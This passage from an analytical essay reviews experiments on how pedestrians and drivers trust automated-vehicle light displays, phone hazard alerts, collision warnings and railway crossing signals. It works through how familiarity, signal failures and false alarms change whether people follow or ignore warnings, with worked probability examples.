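The break-even point also depends on the person. Someone who misses 1 hazard in 20 because of poor eyesight or distraction would be safer relying on Anna's phone alone than on their own perception, because the phone misses only 1 in 100. The same would be true for Anna if her phone missed only 1 in 1,000, though she would be safer still if she also looked. However, to establish from her own experience that the phone was that good, she would have to meet about 3,000 hazards without the phone missing one.

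Some evidence suggests that people would look less. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* cites research in which pedestrians expected automated vehicles to give way more readily and took more risks in front of them. About 40% of Lyu and colleagues' participants agreed that they could put less effort or attention into crossing in front of an automated vehicle. Participants also looked at the braking car less often when it had a display than when it had only a label or a roof sensor. Lyu and colleagues count this as an advantage, which it is if pedestrians use the spare attention to check the next lane, but otherwise the display has begun to replace their own checking.

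The same phone warning therefore protects Anna differently depending on whether she uses it as a second check on her own perception or as a substitute for it. If a manufacturer publishes a miss rate of 1 in 100, that figure describes only how well the warning works as a substitute. To measure its value as a second check, researchers would have to let people get used to the warning in a simulator, switch it off without telling them, and count how many hazards they still notice.

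## Whether familiarity makes people follow a wrong signal

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) came close to running this test in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. They let people get used to a light on an automated car and then, without telling them, switched it on when the car was not going to stop. Anyone still checking the car's motion should have stayed out of its way.

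The outcome tests all three views of trust. If trust grows through use, a run of correct signals should make people more willing to follow a wrong one. If trust comes from institutional backing, an unofficial light should influence them much less. If people rely on their own perception, they should notice that the car isn't slowing down, whatever the light shows.

### A light that came on when the car was not stopping

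The 60 participants were students and staff at the University of Leeds, aged 18 to 35. They could walk freely and see their own bodies in a room whose walls showed a virtual street. In each of 50 trials, a driverless car came round a blind corner at 48 km/h and the participant decided whether to cross a one-lane road in front of it. A thick white band of light around the car's roof and grille pulsed when the car was giving way. The researchers had made the band brighter after some people in pilot tests overlooked it.

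In every block of 12 trials, the car stopped with its light band on six times, stopped with it off twice, and drove on with it off four times. The car therefore always stopped when the light came on. Participants had seen 18 of these correct displays over three blocks, plus one in practice, before the first failure. In that trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at the same speed and reached the participant a little under three seconds later.

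Nineteen of the 53 people in the analysis (36%) were in the road when the car passed. Some were more than a metre into it, where the car would have hit them. The 19 do not include people who at first followed the light and started to walk, but saw in time that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back.

The same 53 people had each done 12 trials in which the car drove on with the light off, and only four of them had ever been in the road as it passed. General carelessness therefore can't explain most of the 19.

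This result gives a rough idea of how much a pedestrian's own checking is still worth once she has got used to a signal. In the example of Anna's phone, which misses 1 hazard in 100, suppose she overlooked the same share of the phone's misses as these participants did. Then both would miss

1/100 × 19/53 ≈ 1/280

of all hazards. That is still better than the 1 in 200 she misses without the phone, but far worse than the 1 in 20,000 she could achieve by looking as carefully as before. (A light on a car is not a phone, and a pedestrian with more than three seconds might do better.)

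The analysis leaves out seven people who had walked in front of cars that didn't stop in more than six of 18 trials, behaviour that Kaleefathullah and colleagues considered unrealistic. Kaleefathullah (2020), in *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!*, a thesis on the same experiment, describes some of them. One crossed every time, whatever the car did, and three hesitated in the middle of the road. Another said he always expected automated cars to stop for him in real life, so he seems to be the kind of pedestrian the experiment was about. But the exclusions make only a moderate difference. The share of all 60 participants who were in the road at the first failure would be 32% if none of the seven was there, and 43% if all of them were.

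In a smaller experiment, nobody followed a wrong "go" signal. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), 18 people walked towards a virtual road 12 times, with a banknote in the middle to tempt them across. A display on the approaching car showed a green person if the car was going to stop and a yellow hand if it wasn't. For nine of the participants, the display was wrong in the ninth trial. Some of them saw a green person on a car that drove on, others saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped, and all nine waited.

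Since the two kinds of error alternated, only four or five people saw the dangerous one. If each of them had a 36% chance of following it, as in Leeds, the chance that none of them did would still be 11 to 17%. They also had more time, because the car came from 39 metres away at 30 km/h and took nearly five seconds to arrive.

People who saw the wrong "wait" signal stayed on the kerb in front of a stopped car, and told the experimenter that they did so because of the yellow hand. Perhaps participants crossed only when the display and the car's motion agreed. This would be a sensible rule, since its errors lead only to a few seconds of waiting, but the people in the road in Leeds cannot have been following it.

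### Knowing what a signal means

In these experiments, "familiarity" can refer to knowing what a signal means, having seen it work, or having seen it fail. At the first failure, the participants in Leeds knew what the light meant and had only seen it work.

The university had told participants in the consent form that a lit band meant the car was yielding, without mentioning any exceptions. This gave them a good reason, beyond their own experience, to believe the signal. Some of the apparent effect of familiarity may therefore have been trust in the researchers, which is closer to institutional backing. However, the instructions also told participants to decide whether to cross based on how the vehicle behaved.

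Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, avoided this problem by giving participants no explanation. The 30 participants, aged 20 to 36, had all lived in Britain for at least ten months. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and stood beside a one-lane road, with a short queue of cars at a red light to the left. Two more cars approached from the right, and participants were asked to cross between them if they felt comfortable doing so. The first car always drove past to join the queue. The second then slowed down, either to let the pedestrian cross or just to join the queue.

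Participants did 30 trials with no display on the second car, 30 with a cyan light band that pulsed slowly around its windscreen, and 30 with headlights that flashed three times. The displays came on whenever the car began to slow down, so they were misleading when it was only slowing for the queue. This happened in six of every 30 trials. (One passage in the paper has the proportions the other way round, but the order of the trials and the statistics both fit 24 trials in which the car gave way and six in which it didn't.)

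The second car hit participants 14 times, 11 of them with the flashing headlights. The analysis included 29 people with six misleading trials each, so collisions happened in 6.3% of the misleading trials. Without a display or with the light band, collisions happened in 0.9% of the trials in which the car was slowing for the queue.

However, only five people had any collisions. Lee and colleagues also left out a thirtieth participant, who had collisions in 17 of 18 such trials. Adding these would bring the total to 31, 16 or 17 of them with headlights. Headlights would still be the most dangerous display, but the contrast would be much weaker.

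The timing of people's crossings is better evidence. Most people either set off while the car was still about 40 metres away or waited until it had almost stopped. In between, it was hard to tell what the car was going to do, and a signal could change whether people crossed. The table gives the share of trials in which participants crossed while the car was between 6 and 39 metres away.

| Display | Car giving way | Car joining the queue |
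|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% |
| Slow pulsing light band | 21% | 7% |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% |

Participants could partly tell from the car's motion whether it was giving way, since they crossed about twice as often when it was. The headlights made them about one and a half times as likely to cross, whether or not the car was giving way. In signal detection terms, the headlights mainly lowered participants' threshold for crossing and did little to improve their sensitivity to whether the car was giving way.

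Flashing headlights are a useful test because they are familiar but have no institutional backing. British drivers commonly flash them to let others go first, although the Highway Code does not accept this use. Participants followed them more readily than the light band, which had no official status either. Habit alone can evidently get some people to follow a signal, even one the authorities discourage. The experiment can't show how much more readily people would have followed an official signal.

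Headlights are also easier to see than the light band, which could explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that visibility was not the only reason, because in earlier research people could see the headlights from further away but did not start crossing in greater numbers when the light band became visible. They also cite a study in which explaining a new display beforehand had much the same effect as familiarity, including making people trust it too much.

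### A correct signal from the wrong car

People can know what a signal means and still apply it too widely. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car could light its display because it is stopping for another pedestrian further down the road. The display would be working correctly, but a pedestrian closer to the car might step out in front of it.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, studied a similar mistake on a virtual street where driverless cars approached in two lanes at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. Each of 45 participants crossed 18 times. Some cars displayed advice to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), some displayed what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), and some had no display. Every display was correct for its own car, but "Walk" on a car in the far lane did not show whether the cars in the near lane would stop.

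The researchers counted people as misled if they both looked at the cars in the other lane and waited for them for less than a minimum time. They based the minimum on similar crossings in which the car giving way had no display. The table shows how many of the 45 people they counted as misled when the far-lane cars gave way and the near-lane cars did not.

| Display on near-lane cars (not stopping) | "Braking" in the far lane | "Walk" in the far lane |
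|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 24 |
| "Driving" | 3 | 4 |
| "Stop" | 5 | 21 |

"Walk" misled far more people than "Braking" did, unless the near-lane cars displayed "Driving". Strangely, "Stop" in the near lane helped little. Perhaps people had trouble remembering which command belonged to which lane, whereas a command and a description are harder to confuse.

A similar error happened in the other direction, and neither wording was safer in every combination. When cars in the near lane gave way and those in the far lane had no display, "Walk" on the near-lane cars misled 19 people about the far lane, and "Braking" misled seven. When the far-lane cars also had displays, "Walk" misled two people and "Braking" misled 13 or 14.

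People may look briefly because the situation is clear, so a short look isn't necessarily dangerous. But people who were misled about a lane were also significantly more likely to have a close call there. Ye and colleagues defined a close call as leaving a car's path less than 1.5 seconds before the car arrived.

Pedestrians may follow "Walk" partly because it is easy to act on. Participants rated displays that gave advice as more useful and satisfying than those that gave descriptions. When only the near-lane cars had displays, participants waited 7.6 seconds with advice and 8.9 seconds with descriptions. Pedestrians may also read "Walk" as they would at an ordinary crossing, where the signal covers all the lanes, and so think that a display on a single car covers more of the road than it does.

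In the study, participants who trusted the displays more had more close calls in the near lane, while those who reported understanding them better had fewer. The same may not be true of ordinary pedestrians, because the participants were all 20 to 28 years old and most had a background in transport. The paper's description of the sample says 35 of the 45 researched or worked in transport, though a later table swaps the figures for those inside and outside the field.

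People can also mistake a signal about what a car is doing for one about what it will do. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024), some displays showed the vehicle's state and others its intention. Participants repeatedly took the state displays to mean that a slowing vehicle was going to give way.

### Having seen a signal work

It is less clear how much the 18 correct displays contributed to the mistakes in Leeds. Over the first three blocks, participants entered the road earlier, felt that crossing was slightly less risky, and reported more trust. Among those who saw the light come on before the car braked, average trust in the trials with later, harder braking rose from 7.35 out of 10 in the first block to 7.83 in the third, according to Kaleefathullah.

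But that is a small rise from a high starting point. Holländer and colleagues had expected trust to start low and grow, and were surprised to find it high from the first trials. The researchers in both experiments had explained the signals beforehand. Most of the trust seems to have come from that explanation, or from what people already believed about automated cars, and only a little from watching the signals work. Anyone in the Leeds experiment who did rely on the signals' record trusted it too much, since 18 correct signals are still compatible with a failure rate of 15%.

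The light band in the headlights experiment is another reason to doubt that a short record is enough. Participants saw it come on in 30 trials, and the car gave way in 24 of them. Yet they crossed in front of a car showing the band no more readily than in front of a car without a display. Lee and colleagues think that people need an explanation or a great deal of experience before they learn what a new signal like this means. Thirty trials may have been too few, especially since the band was misleading in six of them.

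In Leeds, everyone saw the same number of correct signals before the first wrong one. To isolate the effect of having seen a signal work, researchers would have to give everyone the same explanation and vary when the first failure comes. For some people, the first lit display would be wrong, and for others the nineteenth. If many more people stepped out at the nineteenth than at the first, that would be good evidence that correct signals make people less careful.

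Kaleefathullah and colleagues varied the timing of the light. It normally came on one second before the car started braking for half of the participants, and one second after for the other half. They expected the early light to teach people to go without checking the car. At the first failure, however, similar shares of the two groups were in the road, 10 of the 28 people with the early light and 9 of the 25 with the late light.

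This comparison may not have been a fair test of timing. The speeds and distances imply that the early light normally came on when the car was about 46 or 56 metres away, and the late light when it was about 21 or 31 metres away. At the failure, the light came on at 38 metres for everyone. People used to the early light therefore saw it later than usual, which may have made some of them hesitate, while people used to the late light saw it when the car was further away than usual, which may have made crossing look safer.

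### Having seen a signal fail

After the first failure, participants went through another block of 12 trials in which the light was always right. Then it failed again.

| When the light normally came on | In the road at the first failure | In the road at the second failure |
|---|---|---|
| One second before braking | 10 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| One second after braking | 9 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

Nineteen people were in the road when the signal first failed. That single failure cut the number to five when it failed again, and all five had also been in the road the first time, according to Kaleefathullah.

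The groups differed statistically significantly at the second failure (p = 0.019), but in the opposite direction from what the researchers had expected. They suggest that people with the early light had time to check that the car was really braking and still cross early. With the late light, checking would have used up most of the time that the signal saved. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only five people.

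Trust dropped much further than it did in Kraus and colleagues' study, where the simulated car malfunctioned but pulled over safely. Average trust had been between 6.7 and 8.4 out of 10 when the light was on in the third block, depending on the group and how hard the car braked. In the two failures it was between 1.6 and 2.4. As soon as the light was correct again, trust recovered, though not completely, to between 6.5 and 7.4 in the fourth block. The remaining loss was clearest among people with the early light. Both groups also entered the road later than before.

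Participants in the headlights experiment grew more careful too. Thirteen of the 14 collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks, and nine of the 11 with headlights happened in the first or second misleading trial of a block. As the trials went on, participants took longer to start crossing when a car with flashing headlights was giving way, but when the car was only joining the queue, those who crossed tended to set off sooner, while it was still far away. These changes remained when the researchers left out the five people who had collisions, so participants who were never hit also learned.

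The same thing seems to happen outside the laboratory. Lee and colleagues cite research comparing drivers in Malaysia, where indicators are less reliable, with drivers in Britain. The Malaysian drivers paid more attention to how other vehicles moved, while the British drivers relied heavily on the indicators. Both groups knew what an indicator meant, but they differed in how often they had seen one be wrong.

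But people learn from a wrong signal only if they notice it. After Holländer and colleagues' experiment, seven of the nine people who had seen a wrong display answered that the car had behaved as expected. Nobody reported a mistake by the car or the display, although the researchers had explained the symbols beforehand. Trust and perceived safety fell sharply in the trial with the wrong display and recovered in the next one. These participants had stayed on the kerb, so the mistake had no consequences for them and was perhaps easy to forget.

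People were still somewhat cautious. Over the last four trials, the group that saw the wrong display in one of them hesitated in 23.5% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the group that never saw it. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* similarly found that people took the vehicle's movements into account when a display malfunctioned.

People may rely on a signal again before they trust it again. In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?*, trust fell sharply after a vehicle failed to give way. Over the following trials, crossing behaviour soon returned to normal, but trust took longer to recover.

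Knowing what a signal means makes people more likely to follow it when it is wrong. Having seen it work probably does too, although none of these experiments measured that effect separately. Having seen it fail makes them less likely to follow it, at least for a while. This helps explain why people who have used a system for years may be either more or less careful than beginners. Anna, for example, has crossed at thousands of green lights, but if she has never seen one fail, she lacks the experience that would protect her most.

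Learning from failures is dangerous because people learn only after the first mistake. Failures also make correct signals less useful. The people in Leeds who waited longer after the failure did so even though the car was about to stop in all but one of the remaining trials with the light on.

### Harmless cars and frequent failures

One objection to these findings is that a virtual car can't hurt anyone, so people may take a risk on a light in a simulator that they would never take on a street. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had to exclude seven participants who behaved as if nothing could happen to them.

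The objection matters less for comparisons within an experiment. The cars in Leeds were just as harmless when the light was off, yet hardly anyone was then in the road as a car drove past. The headlights, the light band and the car without a display were also equally harmless. Fear of a real car would probably make fewer people follow a wrong signal, but it is hard to see why it would remove the signal's effect. Participants in Leeds also rated the risk of the failures between 7.8 and 8.9 out of 10, so the danger felt real enough to them once they saw it.

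Real vehicles don't always make people cautious either. *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024) describes an automated shuttle at a trade fair. In 208 intersection crossings, pedestrians walked against a red signal 65 times. Most were knowingly testing whether the shuttle would stop. It did, and was sometimes delayed by more than 40 seconds. These visitors were not following a wrong signal, and a trade fair attracts curious people. But they were willing to risk their safety on what they believed about an automated vehicle, even against an official red signal.

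In some ways, a failure was easier to notice in the simulators than it would be on a street. In Leeds there was one car, one lane and nothing else to watch. But the simulation had no sound, so participants could not hear that the car was not slowing down, and some complained about the picture quality.

The signals also failed much more often than a manufacturer would tolerate. The light in Leeds was wrong in two of the 26 trials in which it came on after practice, and the flashing headlights were misleading in one trial out of five. People who meet that many errors have good reason to become careful, so caution probably grew more in these experiments than it would on real roads. If a display is wrong once in many years, few pedestrians will ever experience a first failure, which is what protected people in the experiments at the second.

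The first failure in Leeds is different, because participants did not yet know that the light could be wrong. Their behaviour then is the best available guide to what people might do when a display that has always been right fails. The risk of crossing in front of such a car also depends on how often the display is wrong, so the 36% should not be read as that risk.

Suppose a display wrongly signals "stopping" once in a million crossings. If 36% of pedestrians then step out, the risk is about 1 in 2.8 million per crossing, which would hardly worry Anna. But in a city where people cross in front of such cars a million times a day, about every three days somebody would step out in front of a car that was not stopping. Automatic emergency braking would prevent some of the resulting collisions, depending on how early the car can detect that a pedestrian is about to step out. In Leeds, it would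 have had less than three seconds.

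## What false alarms and missed hazards do to trust

On a real road, a display would rarely signal "stopping" wrongly. The opposite error, a warning that sounds when there is no hazard, is more common. A false alarm usually takes only a moment of a driver's attention, but there can be hundreds of them for every missed hazard, and people judge a system by the errors they notice.

### Why an accurate system gives mostly false alarms

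Take again the very accurate system that detects 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations, and suppose that it warns drivers about pedestrians who are about to step out. If 1 approach in 1,000 is hazardous, only about one warning in eleven is real. Bayes' rule shows what would improve that figure. With the base rate (how common hazards are) at 0.001, the chance that a warning is real is

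(hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

= 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.00999) ≈ 9%.

Reducing false alarms makes a warning much more likely to be real, while better detection hardly helps. If the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that a warning is real rises from 9% to about 50%. If the system caught every hazard but kept the 1% false-alarm rate, the chance would still be 9%. As a rough rule, most warnings are real only if the false-alarm rate is lower than the share of approaches that are hazardous, which gets harder to achieve as roads get safer. If only 1 approach in 10,000 were hazardous, the chance that a warning is real would fall back to 9% even with a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

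Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this argument about collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They added that experience with other technologies had shown how much people dislike false warnings.

A new user might not see a real warning for a long time. If 9% of warnings are real, there is a 39% chance that the first ten are all false. After ten false alarms, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 12 (8%) chance that the next warning is real, which is close to the true 9%. A driver who thinks the next warning is probably false is therefore well calibrated, as long as they still look up.

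Road tests give a less extreme picture. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites a field test in which 66 people drove 49,000 miles with a collision warning. It sounded about once every 100 miles, and 45% of the warnings were false. The average driver would have had about seven warnings, three of them false. The other four were probably not all emergencies, because a warning can have a real cause even when no collision is close.

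### Distrusting warnings and distrusting silence

In Meyer's account of warnings, false alarms make people trust the warnings less, so they should act on them more slowly or less often. When a system misses hazards, people trust its silence less and should spend more time checking for themselves. For example, a driver whose system often gives false alarms but never misses a hazard could still safely look down at the radio while the system is silent. If the system instead misses hazards but never gives a false alarm, the driver should watch the road, and brake at once if the alarm sounds.

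*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people separate false alarms from misses in this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge for faults. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and checking it took some mental arithmetic. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of them with a fault. One group had no aid. Each of the other groups had a voice alarm, which was perfect for one group, missed many faults for another and gave many false alarms for the third. The researchers told students beforehand which type of error to expect.

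| Aid | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right | Response time to a real fault with an alarm | Sensitivity to faults (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Many false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Misses had the effect Meyer's account predicts. Students whose aid missed faults responded to its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid, but they did worse at the joystick task because they kept looking at the gauge. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid. They also did worse at the joystick task when the aid was silent, although its silence was always right. Overall, they detected faults less well than students with no aid.

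Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may come to see the whole system as error-prone. The repeated alarms may also have distracted the students. Another possibility is that students looked at the gauge early to prepare, which was reasonable because the false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and they knew they would almost certainly have to judge the gauge soon. A car's warning system is silent nearly all the time, so a driver has much less reason to prepare. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms make people slower to act on warnings, but weaker evidence that they make drivers distrust a warning system when it is silent.

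### Where to set the threshold

A designer can always reduce false alarms by making the system wait for stronger evidence, but the system will then miss more hazards. The table shows how the system in the first example performs when only its warning threshold changes. The calculation assumes 100,000 approaches, 100 of them hazardous, and the normal distributions commonly used in signal detection theory.

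| False-alarm rate | Hazards caught (of 100) | False alarms | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100 | 9,990 | 1% |
| 1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 82 | 10 | 89% |

To keep catching 99 hazards at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the designer would need a better detector, with a d′ of 5.4 instead of 4.7. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* automation describes the same tradeoff, in which false alarms rise when hazards are rare and the designer insists on few misses. It adds that a person with an aid may do better than the person alone only if false alarms are fairly uncommon.

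Timing creates a similar problem. Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier alert gives the driver more time to avoid a hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary. The sensor may have been wrong, or the situation may resolve itself. A pedestrian walking towards the kerb is a possible hazard three seconds before she reaches it, but she will usually stop.

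The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. If p is the chance of a hazard, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, the system should warn whenever

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should warn whenever the chance of a hazard exceeds about 1 in 1,000. For the detector in the table, this means using the 1% setting, at which ten out of eleven warnings are false. So a careful designer may deliberately choose a system whose warnings are usually false.

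But this reasoning assumes that drivers respond to every warning, however many false ones they have had. If drivers act on 80% of warnings at the 1% setting, the system protects them from about 79 of the 100 hazards (99 × 0.8), not counting any they would have noticed themselves. At the 0.1% setting it catches only 94, but if drivers act on 85% of the warnings, it protects them from about 80. A modest gain in credibility makes up for the extra misses, so designers need to know how much false alarms change what drivers do.

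### False alarms about pedestrians

Alyamani and colleagues tested this with 48 people in a driving simulator built around a real car. Pedestrians stepped into the road in the middle of a block eight times during the drive. Three groups of 12 drivers got an alert each time, through some combination of beeps, a dashboard symbol and a vibrating seat. They also got two false alarms, one beside a parked truck and one near people walking along the street. The fourth group got no alerts. The researchers did not tell any of the drivers about the alerts beforehand.

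The alerts seem to have helped. With them, about 80% of drivers stopped for the pedestrians who came from the left, compared with none without them. The paper calls the overall improvement in stopping significant, but none of the p-values in its main comparison is below 0.05, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

About 20% of drivers with alerts braked at the false alarms, and one, who had all three types of alert at once, stopped completely on an empty stretch of road. A needless stop could cause a rear-end collision in real traffic. Afterwards, 18 of the 36 drivers with alerts said the false alarms had made them more cautious. Seven said they trusted the system less, and three said they had begun to ignore it. Ten were unsure whether they had missed a pedestrian.

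Two false alarms in ten alerts therefore did limited harm, and three-quarters of drivers would still have recommended the system. However, a system on a real road is likely to have a much worse record. Drivers were also asked how false alerts or missed pedestrians had affected them, which may have prompted some complaints, and the study did not measure trust before the false alarms. The ten drivers who thought they might have missed somebody also show that people can't always count false alarms correctly, and a driver who never learns that the road was empty may even credit the system with a correct warning.

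### Errors in a display, by age

*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* tracked trust over a longer series of errors. Nineteen people aged 18 to 40 and 17 aged 65 or over watched videos of a car approaching through a car park at 15 km/h, and imagined that they were about to walk across an empty parking space. A moving light in the windscreen meant that the car would give way, and a steady light meant only that it was driving itself. After 18 trials in which the light was always right, participants had another 18 in which it was wrong six times. In three of these, the light signalled that the car would give way, but the car drove straight past the space. In the other three, the car began to turn into the space, across the pedestrian's path, but the light stayed steady and did not signal that the car would give way.

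Average trust was 4.75 out of 7 after an explanation of the lights, 5.32 after the correct trials and 4.04 after the errors. Six errors lowered trust by more than 18 correct trials had raised it, whereas drivers in Kraus and colleagues' simulator soon regained their trust after a single malfunction. Participants' average rating of how safe they felt also fell, from 5.69 to 4.22. Since everyone saw both kinds of error, the study can't show which kind had the larger effect.

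The older group trusted the display more throughout (5.17 against 4.29 on average), although the two groups were equally inclined to trust automation in general. The fall in trust after the errors did not differ significantly between the groups, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Younger participants' ratings of the display's usefulness did fall significantly more. In earlier work cited in the study, older people adjusted their trust in a faulty decision aid less than younger people did. If this holds at the kerb, older pedestrians, who walk more slowly and are more easily injured, may also take longer to stop trusting a faulty signal.

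### When a glance settles the matter

In one test of phone alerts, people minded missed hazards more than false alarms. In *GlanceAR*, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) fitted a small mirror to a phone so that its rear sensors faced forwards while the user looked down at the screen. The phone then warned of obstacles such as chairs, poles and other people. Eleven adults walked through obstacle courses while playing a game on the phone. Indoors, they tried the mirror with the camera, the mirror without the camera, and a version with no mirror.

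In a separate technical test on the 17 indoor obstacles, both mirror versions detected more than 90% and gave no false alarms. The version without a mirror detected 72% and gave almost nine false alarms per run. Even so, participants looked up about equally often with all three versions, seven or eight times per trial. But there were only eleven participants and they differed greatly, so this result can't rule out an effect of accuracy.

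Participants placed only limited trust in any version, particularly after inconsistent alerts and missed obstacles. One said they would still look up often while walking. But participants tolerated false alarms, and Zhou and colleagues attributed this to how easy the alarms were to check. Glancing up to find no obstacle interrupts the user's game for half a second.

This may explain why the result looks so different from Dixon and colleagues'. Their students had to do arithmetic to find out whether an alarm was false, and so each one was expensive. For a pedestrian with a clear view, a false alarm is cheap, while a miss could put her in front of a car. At a blind corner, or in heavy traffic with many vehicles to check, she can't settle the matter at a glance, and false alarms should do more harm. (The obstacles in the phone study were also much less dangerous than cars, so participants could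 afford to be tolerant.)

### Railway level crossings

The systems in these experiments were new to their users. Flashing lights and gates at railway crossings, by contrast, are well established, and the law requires drivers to stop for them. If trust came mainly from institutional backing, a few false warnings should do little to reduce it.

Observations suggest that false alarms affect whether drivers heed a warning. *Effects of Active Warning Reliability on Motorist Compliance at Highway-Railroad Grade Crossings* (Gil, Multer and Yeh, 2009) describes a study in which researchers filmed drivers in Ontario. At one of the five crossings with automatic warnings, half of the activations were false, and drivers ignored the warning more often there than at the others. But the researchers could not tell why, and that crossing may have differed from the others in many ways.

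Gil and colleagues varied the reliability of the warnings. In their first experiment, people looked at pictures of a lowered gate and decided whether to stop, learning after each answer whether a train had been coming. They tended to stop about as often as the warnings had been real, which is a poor strategy. If 60% of warnings are real, someone who stops at a random 60% of them is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while someone who always stops is right 60% of the time and never goes ahead when a train is coming.

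The second experiment used a driving simulator with 24 crossings. Participants first learned from another set of pictures how reliable the warnings were. Passing the gate before it had fully risen counted as a violation.

| Share of warnings that were real | Violations when no train was coming | Violations when a train was coming | Drove on before the train arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 91% | 74% | 37% |
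| 60% | 80% | 71% | 29% |
| 83% | 66% | 71% | 36% |

Drivers ignored false warnings more often when the system had a worse record. When a train was coming, the record made no significant difference, probably because drivers also looked or listened for the train instead of relying on the warning alone. An established warning can evidently lose drivers' trust, but this experiment doesn't show that the loss makes them more likely to cross in front of a train.

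The violation rates are far too high to apply to real roads. The researchers paid participants extra to finish quickly, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Effects of Active Warning Reliability on Motorist Compliance at Highway-Railroad Grade Crossings* (2009), a short summary of the study, acknowledges that this may have encouraged violations. Ignoring the gates did not save participants a significant amount of time. The effect of reliability is more believable than the rates because the same payment applied at all three reliability levels.

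Drivers can also lose trust in a warning that is correct but early. American railroad crossings usually give at least 20 seconds' warning. If trains trigger the lights at a fixed point on the track, and a train at 100 km/h reaches the crossing 20 seconds later, a train at 25 km/h takes 80 seconds. For most of that time, a driver sees flashing lights and an empty track, which looks like a false alarm.

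*Assessment of Warning Time Needs at Railroad-Highway Grade Crossings* reports on more than 3,500 drivers and 445 trains at three crossings near Knoxville, Tennessee. Many more drivers took risks when the warning lasted longer than 30 to 40 seconds. Impatience with the longer wait may be part of the reason. A driver can believe that a train is coming and still think there is time to cross.

Not all violations reflect distrust. Gil and colleagues cite observations at 37 crossings where 60% of violations happened after the train had passed. These drivers had good evidence that the warning was real, but they had already seen the train go by. A second train could still have been coming on another track.

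Gates can make people wait even if they don't trust the signal. At one crossing in Gil and colleagues' review, 67% of drivers crossed in front of an approaching train when there were only flashing lights, and 38% did so after the railway added gates. Institutional backing can therefore use barriers and penalties to keep people obeying a warning they have come to trust less. A crossing app has no gate, so it has no other way to keep pedestrians on the kerb if false alarms make them stop believing its warnings.

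### False alarms that people understand

So far, "false alarm" has meant any warning without a hazard, but drivers may see an important difference between an alarm that sounds for no apparent reason and one that sounds because a van drifted towards their lane and then moved back. Lees and Lee tested this in a simulator with 64 drivers aged 20 to 35. Each driver encountered 12 harmless events, such as a parked car straightening up, and five dangerous ones.

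One group of 16 had alarms only for the dangerous events, and another had no alarms. The other two groups had 17 alarms each, only five of them for real dangers. In one of these groups, the 12 unneeded alarms sounded at the harmless events, so drivers could see what had set them off. In the other, they sounded 100 metres before or after those events and seemed random.

Two of the warning systems were equally bad by the usual measures, since 71% of each system's alarms were false. Drivers' average trust was 3.8 out of 5 when the false alarms had a visible cause and 2.5 when they seemed random. The perfectly accurate system scored 3.3. Drivers braked at 82% of the false alarms with a visible cause and at 35% of the random ones. In most of the later emergencies, drivers who had heard random alarms braked less and swerved more. Those whose false alarms had a visible cause braked more often than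 any other group, including the one with the accurate system.

The experiment may exaggerate this benefit. Four of the five dangerous events began like the harmless ones, so an alarm about a car straightening up in its parking space prepared drivers for a car that later pulled out. Such alarms would be less useful on an ordinary road. The drive also lasted only 27 minutes, and Lees and Lee warn that drivers may come to find unneeded alarms annoying, even if they understand them well.

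Still, the result shows that people's trust in a warning depends on whether they can see why it sounded, as well as on the share of false alarms. The reason is harder to see with a new warning than with a familiar one, because the user doesn't yet know what sets it off. A label such as "cyclist, left" could help, but most people in the phone study preferred a plain vibration or sound, and some found details hard to take in while they were busy.

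A designer could also change what the warning indicates. In the first example, a warning was correct only if there was a real hazard, such as a pedestrian about to step out, and 9% of warnings were correct. Suppose the warning instead indicates "pedestrian near the kerb", which is true on 1 approach in 20. With the same 99% detection and 1% false alarms, the chance that a warning is correct rises to 84%. However, the system would give about 59 warnings per 1,000 approaches instead of 11, and most of them would be about people who were never going to step out.

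## What drivers do after months with warnings and assistance

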